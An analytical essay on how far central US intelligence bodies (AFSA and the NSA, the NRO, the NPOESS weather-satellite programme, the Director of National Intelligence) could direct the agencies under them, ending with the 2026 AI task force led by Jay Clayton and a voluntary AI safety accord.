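Howe describes the NSA as having "the same resources plus a new charter", and Station HYPO uses very similar words. If they are right, the change from AFSA to the NSA was close to a natural experiment in which authority changed while nearly everything else stayed the same.

The founding order largely supports Howe. In the Department of Defense's *Interim Implementation of NSCID No. 9 Revised* (1952), dated 4 November, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett renamed AFSA the NSA and transferred all of AFSA's personnel, funds, records, equipment and facilities to it. He also kept the existing arrangements for staff and money, so the NSA depended on the services as AFSA had. Major General Ralph Canine, who had succeeded Stone as AFSA's director in July 1951, stayed on as director of the NSA until 1956, so a change of leader cannot explain any early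 difference between the two agencies.

"The same resources" is true only of what the agency itself possessed. In the next paragraph of his order, Lovett put all the Pentagon's collection and production resources under the director's operational and technical control. The stations stayed where they were, with the same crews, but the director could now give them tasks. We would want to measure the effect of this change in authority.

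Several kinds of authority changed at the same time, though. Canine gained the right to command the stations, was no longer subject to the council's veto, reported to the Secretary of Defense instead of the Joint Chiefs, and received a third star. The national board began to decide by majority vote, and he gained a vote on it. If the NSA did better than AFSA, reporting directly to the Secretary may have mattered more than the right to command the stations.

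Timing also complicates the comparison between AFSA and the NSA. The Korean War had already brought AFSA more staff and facilities, so the NSA of 1953 was better equipped than the AFSA of 1950. Rear Admiral Joseph Wenger, who helped design the Joint Operating Plan and was later a deputy director of AFSA, thought that experience with the plan and with AFSA had spared the NSA a good deal of trouble. The services had also seen that a president was willing to take code-breaking away from the Joint Chiefs.

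When AFSA replaced the coordinator, the central body gained hundreds of skilled people and two processing centres but lost access to some of the stations. AFSA was stronger than the coordinator in processing, where it had custody of the assets, but not in interception. Possessing more assets was therefore not enough to make the central body much stronger overall.

The table scores each stage on the five powers. The last column covers the powers in the directive, not necessarily those Canine could use in practice.

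| Power over the services' code-breaking | Coordinator, 1946–49 | AFSA, 1949–52 | NSA under the 1952 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how it is used | Partly: full access to joint positions, restricted access to others | Partly: its own centres, but less access to stations than the coordinator had | Yes: could require information from any unit and inspect its security |
| Fund or defund it | No | No: drew on the services' budgets | No: could only recommend what departments should supply |
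| Assign its tasks | Joint targets only | Mainly fixed stations, under rules set by the services | Yes, apart from control delegated for close support |
| Halt it | No | Only in its own centres | Probably, through binding instructions |
| Appoint or remove those who run it | No | Only in its own centres | Only in its own organisation |

### How long the services held out

The Joint Chiefs soon tried to recover control by proposing that the director of their own staff supervise the NSA, but Secretary of Defense Lovett kept the job in his office. The services kept their separate code-breaking organisations, with administrative control over most of the people and stations. Burns's history ends with the NSA's founding, so it includes no case in which a service appealed against one of the new orders and lost. It shows that the 1952 directive gave the NSA the formal right to prevail in such disputes,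 but not whether the NSA could do so in practice.

The titles of the NSA's later histories suggest that centralization took years to prevail. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the volume on 1945 to 1960 is called *The Struggle for Centralization*, and the next, on 1960 to 1972, is called *Centralization Wins* (Johnson 1995). Titles are a rough guide, but these place the outcome at least eight years after the directive. Meanwhile, in 1958, the NSA also took on responsibility for electronics intelligence, which comes from signals other than communications, such as radar.

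Even then, the services kept much of what they had. On 17 February 1972, a presidential directive established the Central Security Service to join the NSA and the services' code-breaking organisations in a more unified effort, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* (2025). The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Noel Gayler, would also be its chief. He had submitted a plan for it at the start of the month, and most early reactions were negative. The day after the directive, the Joint Chiefs recommended that he rework the plan, according to a Pentagon memorandum quoted in the notes to Gayler's *Aide-Mémoire From the Director, National Security Agency*.

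The plan achieved much less than its sponsors had wanted. The NSA's *The CSS* describes a severe reaction from the services, after which assets stayed under their previous commands. President Nixon and his senior officials, who had proposed the centralisation, were soon preoccupied with Watergate and did not follow it through. When Gayler was promoted that August, a rumour spread among the NSA's civilian staff that this was his reward for sabotaging the plan. The staff did not know how strongly the services had resisted it.

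The Central Security Service seems to have added little to the five powers. It gave the NSA's director a second title and a formal link to the service organisations, but he still depended on their commands for stations and crews. In *Central Security Service (CSS)*, the NSA still describes the body's purpose as "full partnership" with the code-breaking elements of the armed forces, which remain part of the services seventy-four years after Lovett's order.

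## What happened when agencies shared satellite programmes?

After 1952 the armed services kept their listening stations but formally had to take orders from a single director. Spy satellites had no such director at first. The CIA and the Air Force together built the first ones to photograph the Soviet Union, and in 1961 the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which still exists, to run their programmes and a smaller Navy one. In 1994 a presidential order merged the country's civil and military weather satellites under the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS). The White House broke that programme up in 2010, before it had put anything into orbit.

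### A partnership between two officials

The first American satellites to photograph the Soviet Union belonged to a project called CORONA, which President Eisenhower approved in February 1958. The CIA bought the cameras and the capsules that carried the film back to earth. The Air Force supplied the spacecraft and rockets, launched them and recovered the film. Richard Bissell ran the project for the CIA and settled most questions by talking with his Air Force deputy and later with Joseph Charyk, the Under Secretary of the Air Force. Haines, the NRO's own historian, quotes Bissell in the short history *National Reconnaissance Office* as recalling that the work began "in a marvelously informal manner".

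In mid-1961 the Air Force colonel who directed the project cancelled the first flight of a new camera, after the president's science adviser expressed doubts about it. Bissell's assistant thought the Air Force had no authority to do this. He complained to Bissell, who spoke to Charyk, a friend at the top of the Air Force. Charyk put the launch back on the schedule, but the CIA got its way only because Bissell had this friendship.

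Two presidential advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, wanted a more permanent arrangement. *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits* (Richelson, 2003) describes two drafts that Charyk sent to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that July. One would have made Bissell director of a joint office and Charyk his deputy. The other would have given the whole programme to a Pentagon official and reduced the CIA to a supporting role. A note on the drafts' merits favoured the first, but warned that it would depend on "mutual understanding and trust" between the two people in charge.

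McNamara signed the first version. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence and head of the CIA, objected, partly because he did not want a CIA officer blamed for a fiasco. The CIA's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had failed that April. The agreement of 6 September 1961 therefore made the two men joint directors. Haines says the agreement divided the work between the agencies, but Richelson points out that the letter recording it gave neither agency specific responsibilities.

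By February 1962 Bissell had left the CIA. His successor in reconnaissance, Herbert Scoville, did not know how much had depended on Bissell's personal dealings with Charyk, and sent colonels with little authority to NRO meetings. Charyk complained that getting information out of the CIA was "like pulling teeth".

### Four agreements in four years

The agencies signed a second agreement in May 1962. It gave the NRO a single director and, according to Haines, control over all reconnaissance spending, including the CIA's. Charyk took the post, but his first directive kept the agencies apart. Program A held the Air Force's satellites, Program B the CIA's and Program C the Navy's. Each programme kept its own staff. Until 1971, the director of the Office of Naval Intelligence also headed Program C.

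A third agreement, in March 1963, gave the director much more power. One clause, quoted in Richelson's (2000) collection of the founding documents, let him assign "all project tasks" to suitable parts of the Pentagon or the CIA and change those assignments later, so on paper he could take a satellite away from the agency that was building it.

The fighting between the Air Force and the CIA then got worse. The Air Force believed that it did 90% of the work. It had hundreds of people on CORONA in California, where the CIA had two officers, both of them Air Force men on loan. The Air Force was also more interested in tactical intelligence for military operations, while the CIA cared more about strategic intelligence for national leaders. According to a CIA draft of May 1965, which the NRO has since released, the first agreement merely described the existing partnership, the second gave the Air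 Force the lead, and the third gave it "virtual control".

Each side withheld information from the other. John McCone, who had replaced Dulles, said that he "never knew the first damn thing" about the NRO's budget. Brockway McMillan, who had replaced Charyk, complained that the CIA would not disclose data on its programmes. McMillan had the right to reassign the CIA's work but knew too little about it to use that right well, which is close to the situation in Aghion and Tirole's model.

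In May 1964 the president's intelligence advisory board proposed that the Air Force's part of the NRO engineer, buy and operate all reconnaissance satellites. McCone fought the proposal, and nobody acted on it. The CIA meanwhile kept working on two new satellites, HEXAGON for photography and RHYOLITE for intercepting signals.

The fourth agreement, of 13 August 1965, ended the worst of the conflict. It created an executive committee made up of the Director of Central Intelligence, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the president's science adviser. The committee approved the budget, divided research money between the agencies and gave each new sensor to the agency best equipped to develop it. If its members could not agree, the Secretary of Defense decided. The NRO's director could start, change or terminate development programmes, subject to the committee's review. Richelson regards the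 agreement as a significant victory for the CIA. Haines calls it a compromise and thinks it worked well for making decisions.

Defense Secretary McNamara used satellite intelligence to judge what weapons the services needed. If the Air Force had controlled the satellites, it would have had an enormous advantage in arguing for its own weapons. Haines reports that McNamara often sided with CIA Director McCone for this reason, even though the Air Force was part of the Pentagon. The CIA could accept McNamara as arbiter of its disputes with the Air Force because he needed the agency as a counterweight.

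### Did the rivalry produce better satellites?

Haines argues that competition pushed both agencies to the cutting edge. CORONA offers some support. The Air Force had its own project, SAMOS, whose main design was meant to scan film in orbit and radio the pictures to Earth. Eisenhower's advisers concluded in August 1960 that this method would not produce good enough pictures soon, and SAMOS never became operational. CORONA, begun as a stopgap until SAMOS was ready, was still flying fourteen years later. But this is a reason to fund two designs, not to let two agencies fight. The CIA and the Air Force were on good terms when they developed CORONA, and a single office with enough money could have backed both approaches.

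HEXAGON and RHYOLITE are better evidence, because the CIA worked on them during the quarrel. If the president had accepted his advisory board's proposal, the CIA would presumably have lost both. The CIA also returned to the problem that SAMOS had failed to solve. According to The Space Review, Albert Wheelon, who ran the CIA's work on new intelligence technologies, was watching televised football in 1963 when he realised that satellites could relay reconnaissance pictures in the same way. He had a colleague, Leslie Dirks, start work on a system that would send pictures back almost at once. If the Air Force had held a monopoly, it might have been slow to try again after SAMOS.

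Nobody can know what a single office would have built with the same money. Rivalry is also easier to defend when the government can afford both competitors, and in this case money was plentiful. Haines writes that cost was "rarely a question asked".

By the end of the Cold War, official opinion had turned against the NRO's three-programme structure. In 1988 the NRO's director, Edward Aldridge, planned to bring the office's scattered parts together near Washington, including the Air Force's satellite office in Los Angeles. He and the heads of the three programmes then signed a memorandum of agreement committing them to the change, which suggests that he wanted their consent and did not rely on an order alone. In 1992 a panel under Robert Fuhrman, a former head of the aerospace company Lockheed, found that the structure led to "counterproductive competition" and made it harder to build loyalty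 to the NRO. A presidential directive of 30 March 1992 replaced Programs A, B and C with directorates for imaging, signals intelligence and communications, in each of which Air Force, CIA and Navy staff worked together.

Fuhrman's and Haines's findings can both be true. In the early 1960s nobody knew which designs would work, so it made sense to have a second team in case the first one's design failed. By 1992 the technology was more mature and the NRO expected smaller budgets.

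The agencies' hold on their own satellites weakened slowly. Nautilus Institute's *The Higher Management of Pine Gap*, a study of an American satellite ground station in Australia, finds that the CIA effectively managed one signals satellite programme from 1970 until the mid-1990s, despite a constant struggle with the NRO. The NRO then became "completely ascendant", about thirty years after the 1963 agreement gave its director the power to reassign work. The reorganisation probably helped, but the Cold War ended at almost the same time.

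### Merging the weather satellites

The armed forces had abandoned a shared weather satellite once before. In 1961 NASA and the Department of Commerce were developing satellites to meet all civil and military forecasting needs. CORONA could not photograph through cloud, so Charyk needed weather forecasts, and he doubted that the civil programme would deliver them. He set up a separate programme inside the NRO. It launched its first satellite on 23 August 1962 and had put four into orbit by 1964, when the planned civil system had not yet launched any. The Air Force took over the military programme in 1965.

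Three decades later, in May 1994, President Clinton directed the Pentagon and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and ocean agency in the Department of Commerce, to combine their two satellite systems. The merger was meant to save $1.3 billion on a programme then expected to cost $6.5 billion, according to the House Science Committee (2011). NOAA managed the overall programme and would operate the satellites. The Air Force ran the acquisition, and NASA brought in new technology. SpaceNews reports that NOAA and the Air Force split the cost evenly each year.

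The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked what happened next. The table uses figures from its 2009 report, *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites*.

| | Contract, August 2002 | Restructuring, June 2006 | Estimates, April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $7 billion | $12.5 billion | $13.95 billion, likely to grow by about $1 billion |
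| Main satellites | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Launch of a demonstration satellite | May 2006 | January 2010 | January 2011 |
| Launch of the first main satellite | April 2009 | January 2013 | March 2014 |

By the time of the break-up, the cost estimate was about $15 billion, according to GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010). That is about $3.75 billion for each main satellite, up from less than $1.2 billion in 2002, although the later estimates also cover more years of operation. The 2006 restructuring also reduced what the satellites would do, cutting the instruments from 13 to 9 and the data products from 55 to 39.

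The 2006 cuts also show that the Pentagon had more power than its partners. The House Science and Technology Committee's *Setting New Courses for Polar Weather Satellites and Earth Observations* (2010) explains that Pentagon procurement rules applied to the whole programme because the Air Force managed the purchase. When costs overran by more than 25%, the law required the Pentagon to certify the programme before it could continue. Teams from all three agencies worked on the certification, and NOAA and NASA agreed to the result, but the cuts affected climate measurement most. The programme's executive committee restored two of the climate instruments in 2008.

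### Who attended, and who could decide

The members of that executive committee were the heads of NOAA and NASA and the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition. Only the under secretary could approve the programme's cost, schedule and capabilities, or major changes to them. GAO found that the acquisition under secretary had never attended a meeting. The Under Secretary of the Air Force went instead, with authority to attend but not to make acquisition decisions. Charyk had held the same Air Force post in 1961, but with full authority over the Pentagon's reconnaissance.

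So the committee's agreements were not always final. Its members settled the programme's cost and schedule baseline, but the acquisition office overruled them, which led to several months of renegotiation. They also agreed on a new memorandum between the agencies, which the Secretary of Commerce and the head of NASA signed but the under secretary refused to sign. That dispute lasted over a year and was about whether the under secretary had to "consult" the committee's members about NPOESS or "coordinate" with them.

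The committee also had trouble getting information and following up on its orders. The agencies disagreed about information security for two years before anyone told the committee. Pentagon officials accused two senior NOAA officials of filtering what reached the committee, which NOAA and the programme's chief executive denied. Between March 2007 and December 2008 the committee requested at least 18 actions, and GAO could confirm that 7 of them had been completed. In July 2007 the Pentagon replaced the programme's chief executive, although GAO had advised it to wait until all the instruments for the demonstration satellite had been delivered.

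Pentagon officials replied that the under secretary's absence was not the root cause of the committee's problems. Their argument had some merit, because 18 of the 22 serious risks that reached the committee in 2008 concerned two troublesome sensors, and better attendance would not have fixed faults such as overstressed semiconductors. CORONA's first eleven launches had also failed, even though the partnership that ran it was widely admired. Still, independent reviewers told GAO that the three-agency structure made the sensor problems harder to solve, because any agency could reopen a decision. GAO's figures do not show how much of the cost came from bad engineering and how much from bad management.

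At a congressional hearing in June 2009, one member called the arrangement "an untenable partnership", and others thought separate satellites might be preferable even if they cost more, according to Satellite Today (2009). The administration ended the joint purchase the following February. The White House's *Restructuring the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010) attributes the programme's problems to three agencies of different sizes having "divergent objectives and different acquisition procedures". NOAA and NASA took the satellites that cross the equator in the afternoon, the Pentagon took the morning ones, and they kept a shared ground system. GAO warned that each agency might now neglect the others' needs. NOAA's satellite division asked for $831 million more in 2011 than it had received the year before, mainly to take over its part of the programme.

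| Power | NRO under the 1965 agreement | NPOESS executive committee |
|---|---|---|
| See how the asset is used | Yes: the director could require agencies to report on all their programmes | Partly: regular reports, but some disputes reached it late |
| Fund or defund it | Yes: its committee approved a single budget, subject to the Secretary of Defense | No: two departments each paid half |
| Assign its tasks | Partly: it assigned development work, but the Director of Central Intelligence set the priorities for targets | Partly: it chose instruments, if the Pentagon's acquisition chief agreed |
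| Halt it | Yes for development, subject to its committee | No: the acquisition chief had the final say |
| Appoint or remove those who run it | Probably not: the agencies supplied the programme heads | No: the Pentagon replaced the chief executive |

### Why the NRO outlasted NPOESS

The NRO and NPOESS differed in who took part in their committees' meetings, rather than in whether they had a single decision-maker. The NRO's agencies fought hardest between 1963 and 1965, when its director had his broadest powers, and the settlement moved some of those powers to a committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence could commit their own organisations there, and the Secretary of Defense stepped in only if they failed to agree. NPOESS had a committee of three and a Pentagon official with the last word, but the committee's most powerful member stayed away and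 could undo an agreement after the others had made it.

The NRO also had much better access to money. It had the highest national priority and one consolidated budget, so its committee could often give both agencies something. NPOESS depended on two departments' budgets every year. In 2009 an independent review found the programme's funding inadequate, and its managers were halting work on some instruments to pay for repairs to others, which raised the cost of the halted work. But more money would not have settled the argument over "consult" and "coordinate".

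Having a shared customer explains less than one might expect about how well agencies worked together. A single intelligence board gave the NRO its requirements, but the Air Force and the CIA never resolved their disagreement over tactical and strategic intelligence. They were equally urgent, however, because both wanted pictures of the Soviet Union as soon as possible. NOAA and the Air Force did not share that urgency. NOAA launched its last old-style polar satellite in February 2009, and a failure could have left a gap in its afternoon data. The Air Force still had three satellites to launch and could spread them out. Each month of delay therefore hurt NOAA more, which made it easier for the Pentagon to hold out.

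Secrecy kept the number of people involved in the NRO small and spared it public hearings, but it also helped the agencies hide things from each other. The NRO has survived without most of that secrecy since the Pentagon acknowledged the office's existence in September 1992. Secrecy may mainly affect how the NRO compares with NPOESS, because the evidence on each comes from a different kind of source. GAO's auditors read the NPOESS committee's minutes and published its failures, while Haines wrote the NRO's history for the NRO, largely from records that outsiders could not see. Two years after the Pentagon acknowledged the NRO, senators accused it of concealing the cost of its new headquarters. An official review found no intent to mislead Congress, but found that the NRO had broken budgeting guidelines.

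Two other differences probably mattered at least as much. The NRO began with a working satellite, CORONA, which had returned its first film in August 1960, and no president would lightly disrupt it. NPOESS still had nothing in orbit sixteen years after Clinton's directive. The NRO also left each agency to develop most of its own satellites, although the CIA still needed Air Force rockets. NPOESS put both agencies' instruments on the same spacecraft, so one late sensor could delay everybody, and three agencies had to agree to any change. The arrangement that replaced it in 2010, with separate satellites and a shared ground system, looks rather like the old Programs A and B. If this explanation is right, the NRO lasted partly because, for its first thirty years, it seldom had to make an agency build something it did not want.

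## Has the Director of National Intelligence been able to direct the agencies?

The Director of Central Intelligence, who sat on the NRO's executive committee after 1965, ran the CIA, advised the president and, from 1947, was nominally responsible for coordinating the other departments' intelligence work. That last job came with little money. The NSA, the NRO and most of the other expensive agencies belonged to the Pentagon, which held roughly four-fifths of the intelligence budget. In 2004 Congress moved the coordinating job from the head of the CIA to a new official, the Director of National Intelligence. Clark (2014), in *Statutory Struggles of Administrative Agencies*, traces both reforms to surprise attacks, the 1947 one to Pearl Harbor and the 2004 one to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

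### A declaration of war that changed little

Presidents and Congress had tried to strengthen the older post of Director of Central Intelligence. In 1978 President Carter gave the director "full and exclusive authority" to approve the national intelligence budget that went to the White House. President Reagan's 1981 order dropped that wording. In 1996 Congress gave the director a deputy to manage the intelligence community, but the agencies still received and spent their own money.

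On 4 December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memo, "We are at war." He wanted no people or resources spared, in the CIA or the rest of the intelligence community. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, concluded in 2004 that the memo had little overall effect. The NSA's director thought it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, because they believed they were already doing all they could.

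The Commission blamed the limits of Tenet's post. He had to direct agencies he did not control, did not receive their funding, and knew little about how they spent it. The memo is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because nobody refused an order. Two agencies each thought a general appeal applied to the other, and a clearer instruction might have prevented that. Still, a director who could see the NSA's spending would have found out within months whether the agency had moved people to the problem.

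### What the 2004 law provided

The Commission wanted a national intelligence director in the White House who would receive the agencies' money directly and choose the candidates to lead them. Congress passed a weaker version, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, that December. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had held up the bill because he feared that it would interfere with field commanders' access to the satellites they relied on.

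Under the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence*, the director may not run the CIA or any other agency in the intelligence community. The post must also be outside the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. Separating the post from the job of running the CIA gave the new director time to manage the whole community, but it also took away the one large agency that Tenet and his predecessors could command.

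The director's strongest powers concern money. The National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence that serves the whole government, has exceeded $70 billion in recent years. According to the U.S. Code, the director "develop[s] and determine[s]" this budget before the president approves it. After Congress approves the money, the White House budget office releases it at the director's "exclusive direction". But the money then passes through the departments that contain the agencies. The NSA's share, for example, goes through the Pentagon. If a department's financial officer ignores the director's instructions, the director must report this to the president and Congress within 15 days. The director only takes part in drawing up the budget for the separate Military Intelligence Program, which funds intelligence for military operations.

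Priorities often change after Congress has voted the money, when the director has much less power to respond. Before 2004, a department head could block a transfer of funds from one of the department's agencies by objecting. The director can now overrule such an objection, but only if the total moved out of a department or agency in one year is less than $150 million and less than 5% of its funds under the program.

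| Agency's annual funds | 5% of those funds | Limit on what the director can move out without consent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $3 billion | $150 million | $150 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $150 million, or 1.5% |

The limit on how much the director can take each year is the same for all agencies with budgets above $3 billion, so the director can take only a smaller share of the larger budgets. The limit applies to "any department or agency, as appropriate", which leaves unclear whether the NSA and the NRO each have their own limit or share one with the rest of the Pentagon. If they share one, the director can take less than $150 million a year from the whole Pentagon, including both agencies.

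Every transfer also needs the approval of the White House budget office. The money must go to a more important intelligence activity, and the transfer must meet an emergent need or make the work more effective or efficient. The director can exceed the ceiling or end an acquisition programme only if the head of the department losing the money agrees, and so can move only small sums without that agreement.

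The director can move staff between agencies for up to two years, under procedures worked out with the departments concerned. The National Security Act requires the Secretary of Defense to get the director's agreement before recommending anyone to lead the NSA or the NRO, and the director recommends a candidate to run the CIA. These powers over appointments are useful, but the law does not let the director dismiss the head of any of the three agencies.

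The provision on tasking is broadly worded. The director is to "manage and direct the tasking" of collection and analysis, and to settle conflicts over how the agencies use their collection assets. This power does not apply where the president directs otherwise, or where the Secretary of Defense assigns tasks under arrangements agreed with the director. The second exception resembles the NSA's delegation of listening stations to field commanders after 1952, but here the secretary and the director must agree on the terms.

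Section 1018 of the law, a savings clause, told the president to issue guidelines for carrying out the director's powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. The laws it lists include the one that gives the Secretary of Defense authority over the whole Pentagon, including the NSA and the NRO. The clause leaves the director's powers in place, but it gives department heads a legal argument against almost any instruction they dislike. This fits the prediction drawn from Zegart's work, since the Pentagon and its allies in Congress had helped shape the law.

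*Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (Best, Cumming and Masse, 2007) reported that some observers already doubted whether the law gave the director enough authority. In February 2008 the second director, Mike McConnell, told senators that he had neither operational control of the agencies nor direct authority over their staff.

President Bush then tried to limit what section 1018 could block. His July 2008 order required agencies to carry out the director's instructions. A department head who thought an instruction violated section 1018 had to take the matter to the director, the National Security Council or the president. The NSA's 1952 directive had similarly made the objecting service responsible for appealing.

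### The CIA refuses an instruction

In May 2009 the third director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose his own senior representative in each foreign country. The CIA's station chief, who runs the agency's work in that country, had always filled this role. Blair expected to keep the station chief in most places, but wanted the option to pick someone from another agency where, for example, the NSA did most of the intelligence work. The next day Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told his stations to disregard the instruction.

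Both Blair and Panetta could find support in the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) quotes the provision requiring the director to "oversee the coordination" of the agencies' relationships with foreign bodies, under the direction of the president. Another provision makes the head of the CIA responsible for coordinating relationships with foreign intelligence services, but "under the direction of" the Director of National Intelligence. Blair seems to have had the better legal case, since the law put him above Panetta on this subject.

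The White House took about six months to decide, and in November it sided with the CIA. Blair left office the following May, after other disagreements with the White House.

Blair lost to an agency whose director reported to him by law, in a dispute where he had formal authority and knew what he wanted. Section 1018 can't explain his defeat, because it protects the heads of departments and the CIA does not belong to a department. Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover the case either, because nobody in it disobeys. Residual control explains the defeat better, because the CIA had the stations, the staff and the relationships with foreign services, and it kept using them while the White House considered the question. Wilson's view of agencies also fits, because running stations abroad is one of the CIA's critical tasks.

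The CIA's position had some merit, because foreign intelligence services might not have known whom to deal with if the station chief no longer spoke for all American intelligence. But whether or not Blair's plan was wise, his office could not make the CIA follow it. The White House's decision also showed other agencies that they could defy the director and succeed.

### What the office achieved by persuasion

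Defenders of the office point out that directors have often got results without winning such quarrels. The director's office took over the president's daily intelligence briefing from the CIA and included more work from other agencies. It also oversees the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from several agencies work on the same reports. But those analysts could still miss important connections. Several agencies held information about a man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the centre was not adequately organised for its job.

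The most lasting change may be to careers. The law requires the director to make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion to certain posts. An NSA official who wants such a post has a reason to spend a year or two at the CIA. In Alonso and colleagues' terms, this should make managers less partial to their own agency, much as BP's promotions did. The requirement works slowly, and nobody has measured how much it has changed decisions in disputes.

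James Clapper, who succeeded Blair in 2010 and stayed for more than six years, relied heavily on persuasion. He had led two Pentagon intelligence agencies and had been the Pentagon's top intelligence official, so he knew most of the people he had to persuade. He appointed managers for particular regions and topics, who coordinated the agencies' work but had no command over them.

Clapper also got the agencies to share computing. Each agency did part of the work for all the others, and the CIA and the NSA provided the cloud services. The CIA provided its part through a 2013 contract with Amazon, reportedly worth $600 million. The agencies seem to have accepted the shared cloud more readily than a common desktop system, which changed how their own employees worked. Falling budgets helped Clapper, because sharing let the agencies save money without giving up missions. A central body can therefore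 organise shared computing when the agencies benefit, but this case does not show whether Clapper could have made the NSA give up capacity it needed.

He had less success changing how intelligence was funded. In 2010 he got the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, to agree in principle that the national intelligence budget should leave the Pentagon's accounts. Congress blocked the change because the committees that approved the Pentagon's budget would also have lost influence.

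There is some evidence that the director can stop agencies' programmes. In 2005 the first director, John Negroponte, stopped work on a troubled new line of photographic satellites, and in 2007 McConnell cancelled a stealth satellite, according to press reports. These decisions were possible because the law gives the director and the Secretary of Defense a joint say over major Pentagon intelligence purchases. But the head of the NRO had reportedly recommended the first cancellation, and both programmes had powerful critics because of cost overruns. A director can apparently halt a failing programme that others also want to stop, which is easier than halting one that the agencies still support.

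### A smaller office

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would cut the office's staff by about 40% and save more than $700 million a year. She argued that the office had become bloated. Two months earlier Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed capping its staff at 650.

Further cuts followed in June 2026 under acting director Bill Pulte. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the office put a senior official on leave, and that staff on loan from other agencies had apparently returned to them. The office depends on borrowed staff for part of its knowledge of the agencies and loses that knowledge when they leave. These staff also have careers to return to in the agencies they help oversee.

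Some critics want to abolish the office, arguing that it adds a layer of management without the power to enforce its decisions, and that the agencies could coordinate by themselves. Blair's defeat supports the first part of this argument. But someone would still have to combine the agencies' budgets and settle their conflicts. If that job returned to the CIA's director, a rival would again be coordinating the Pentagon's agencies. If it went to the White House, either a small staff would have to do it or the White House would have to build a new office much like the old one.

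The cuts reduced the office's capacity to use its legal powers but left the powers unchanged. The director still has the right to audit an agency's spending, for instance, but needs auditors who understand it. If Aghion and Tirole are right, the agencies may respond by taking more initiative, so the cuts could do some good if the lost staff mostly duplicated the agencies' own work. The cuts would do the most harm in disputes like the one over the 10,000 chips, where the office needs to know whether an agency's excuse is true.

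McDaniel (2026), in *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*, reports that the backlash against Pulte's appointment doomed an effort to renew an important surveillance power. Trump named Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, on 11 June. The Senate confirmed him in late July, according to Law360's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton As National Intelligence Chief*, and he took office in August as the ninth director in 21 years.

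### The Super Intelligence Force

Two months later Clayton also became head of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force on AI. Trump gave it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, according to his post announcing it, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that he did not explain what powers it would have.

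The White House has published little about the charter. The Hindustan Times, drawing on other media reports, describes a body that studies risks and makes recommendations on subjects including finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biological threats. It is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department and other agencies, and to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. It must give Trump a report within 120 days, which must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation.

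Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Treasury secretary, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, also take part as outsiders.

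Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120 days. The force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the leaders divided the work, with Michael taking reporting and response, Kupor critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of carrying out a voluntary safety accord that AI companies had signed in September.

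The force's leaders warned the companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any enforcement.

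The Justice Department then created its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this group coordinates the department's AI cases and is its main point of contact with Clayton's force. The Attorney General designates the co-chairs, and the founding memorandum assigns the group to recommend enforcement priorities. Clayton can ask the department to bring a case, but the arrangement does not require the department to agree.

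Clayton's position grew stronger in November, when he became acting National Cyber Director in place of Cairncross. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that he will serve until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. The law that bars him from running an intelligence agency does not stop him from holding this post. The post temporarily gives him a White House staff for cyber policy, now that his intelligence office has shrunk.

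On 3 December members of the force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord remains nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline therefore breaks no rule, although the dates make it easier to see whether it has kept its word.

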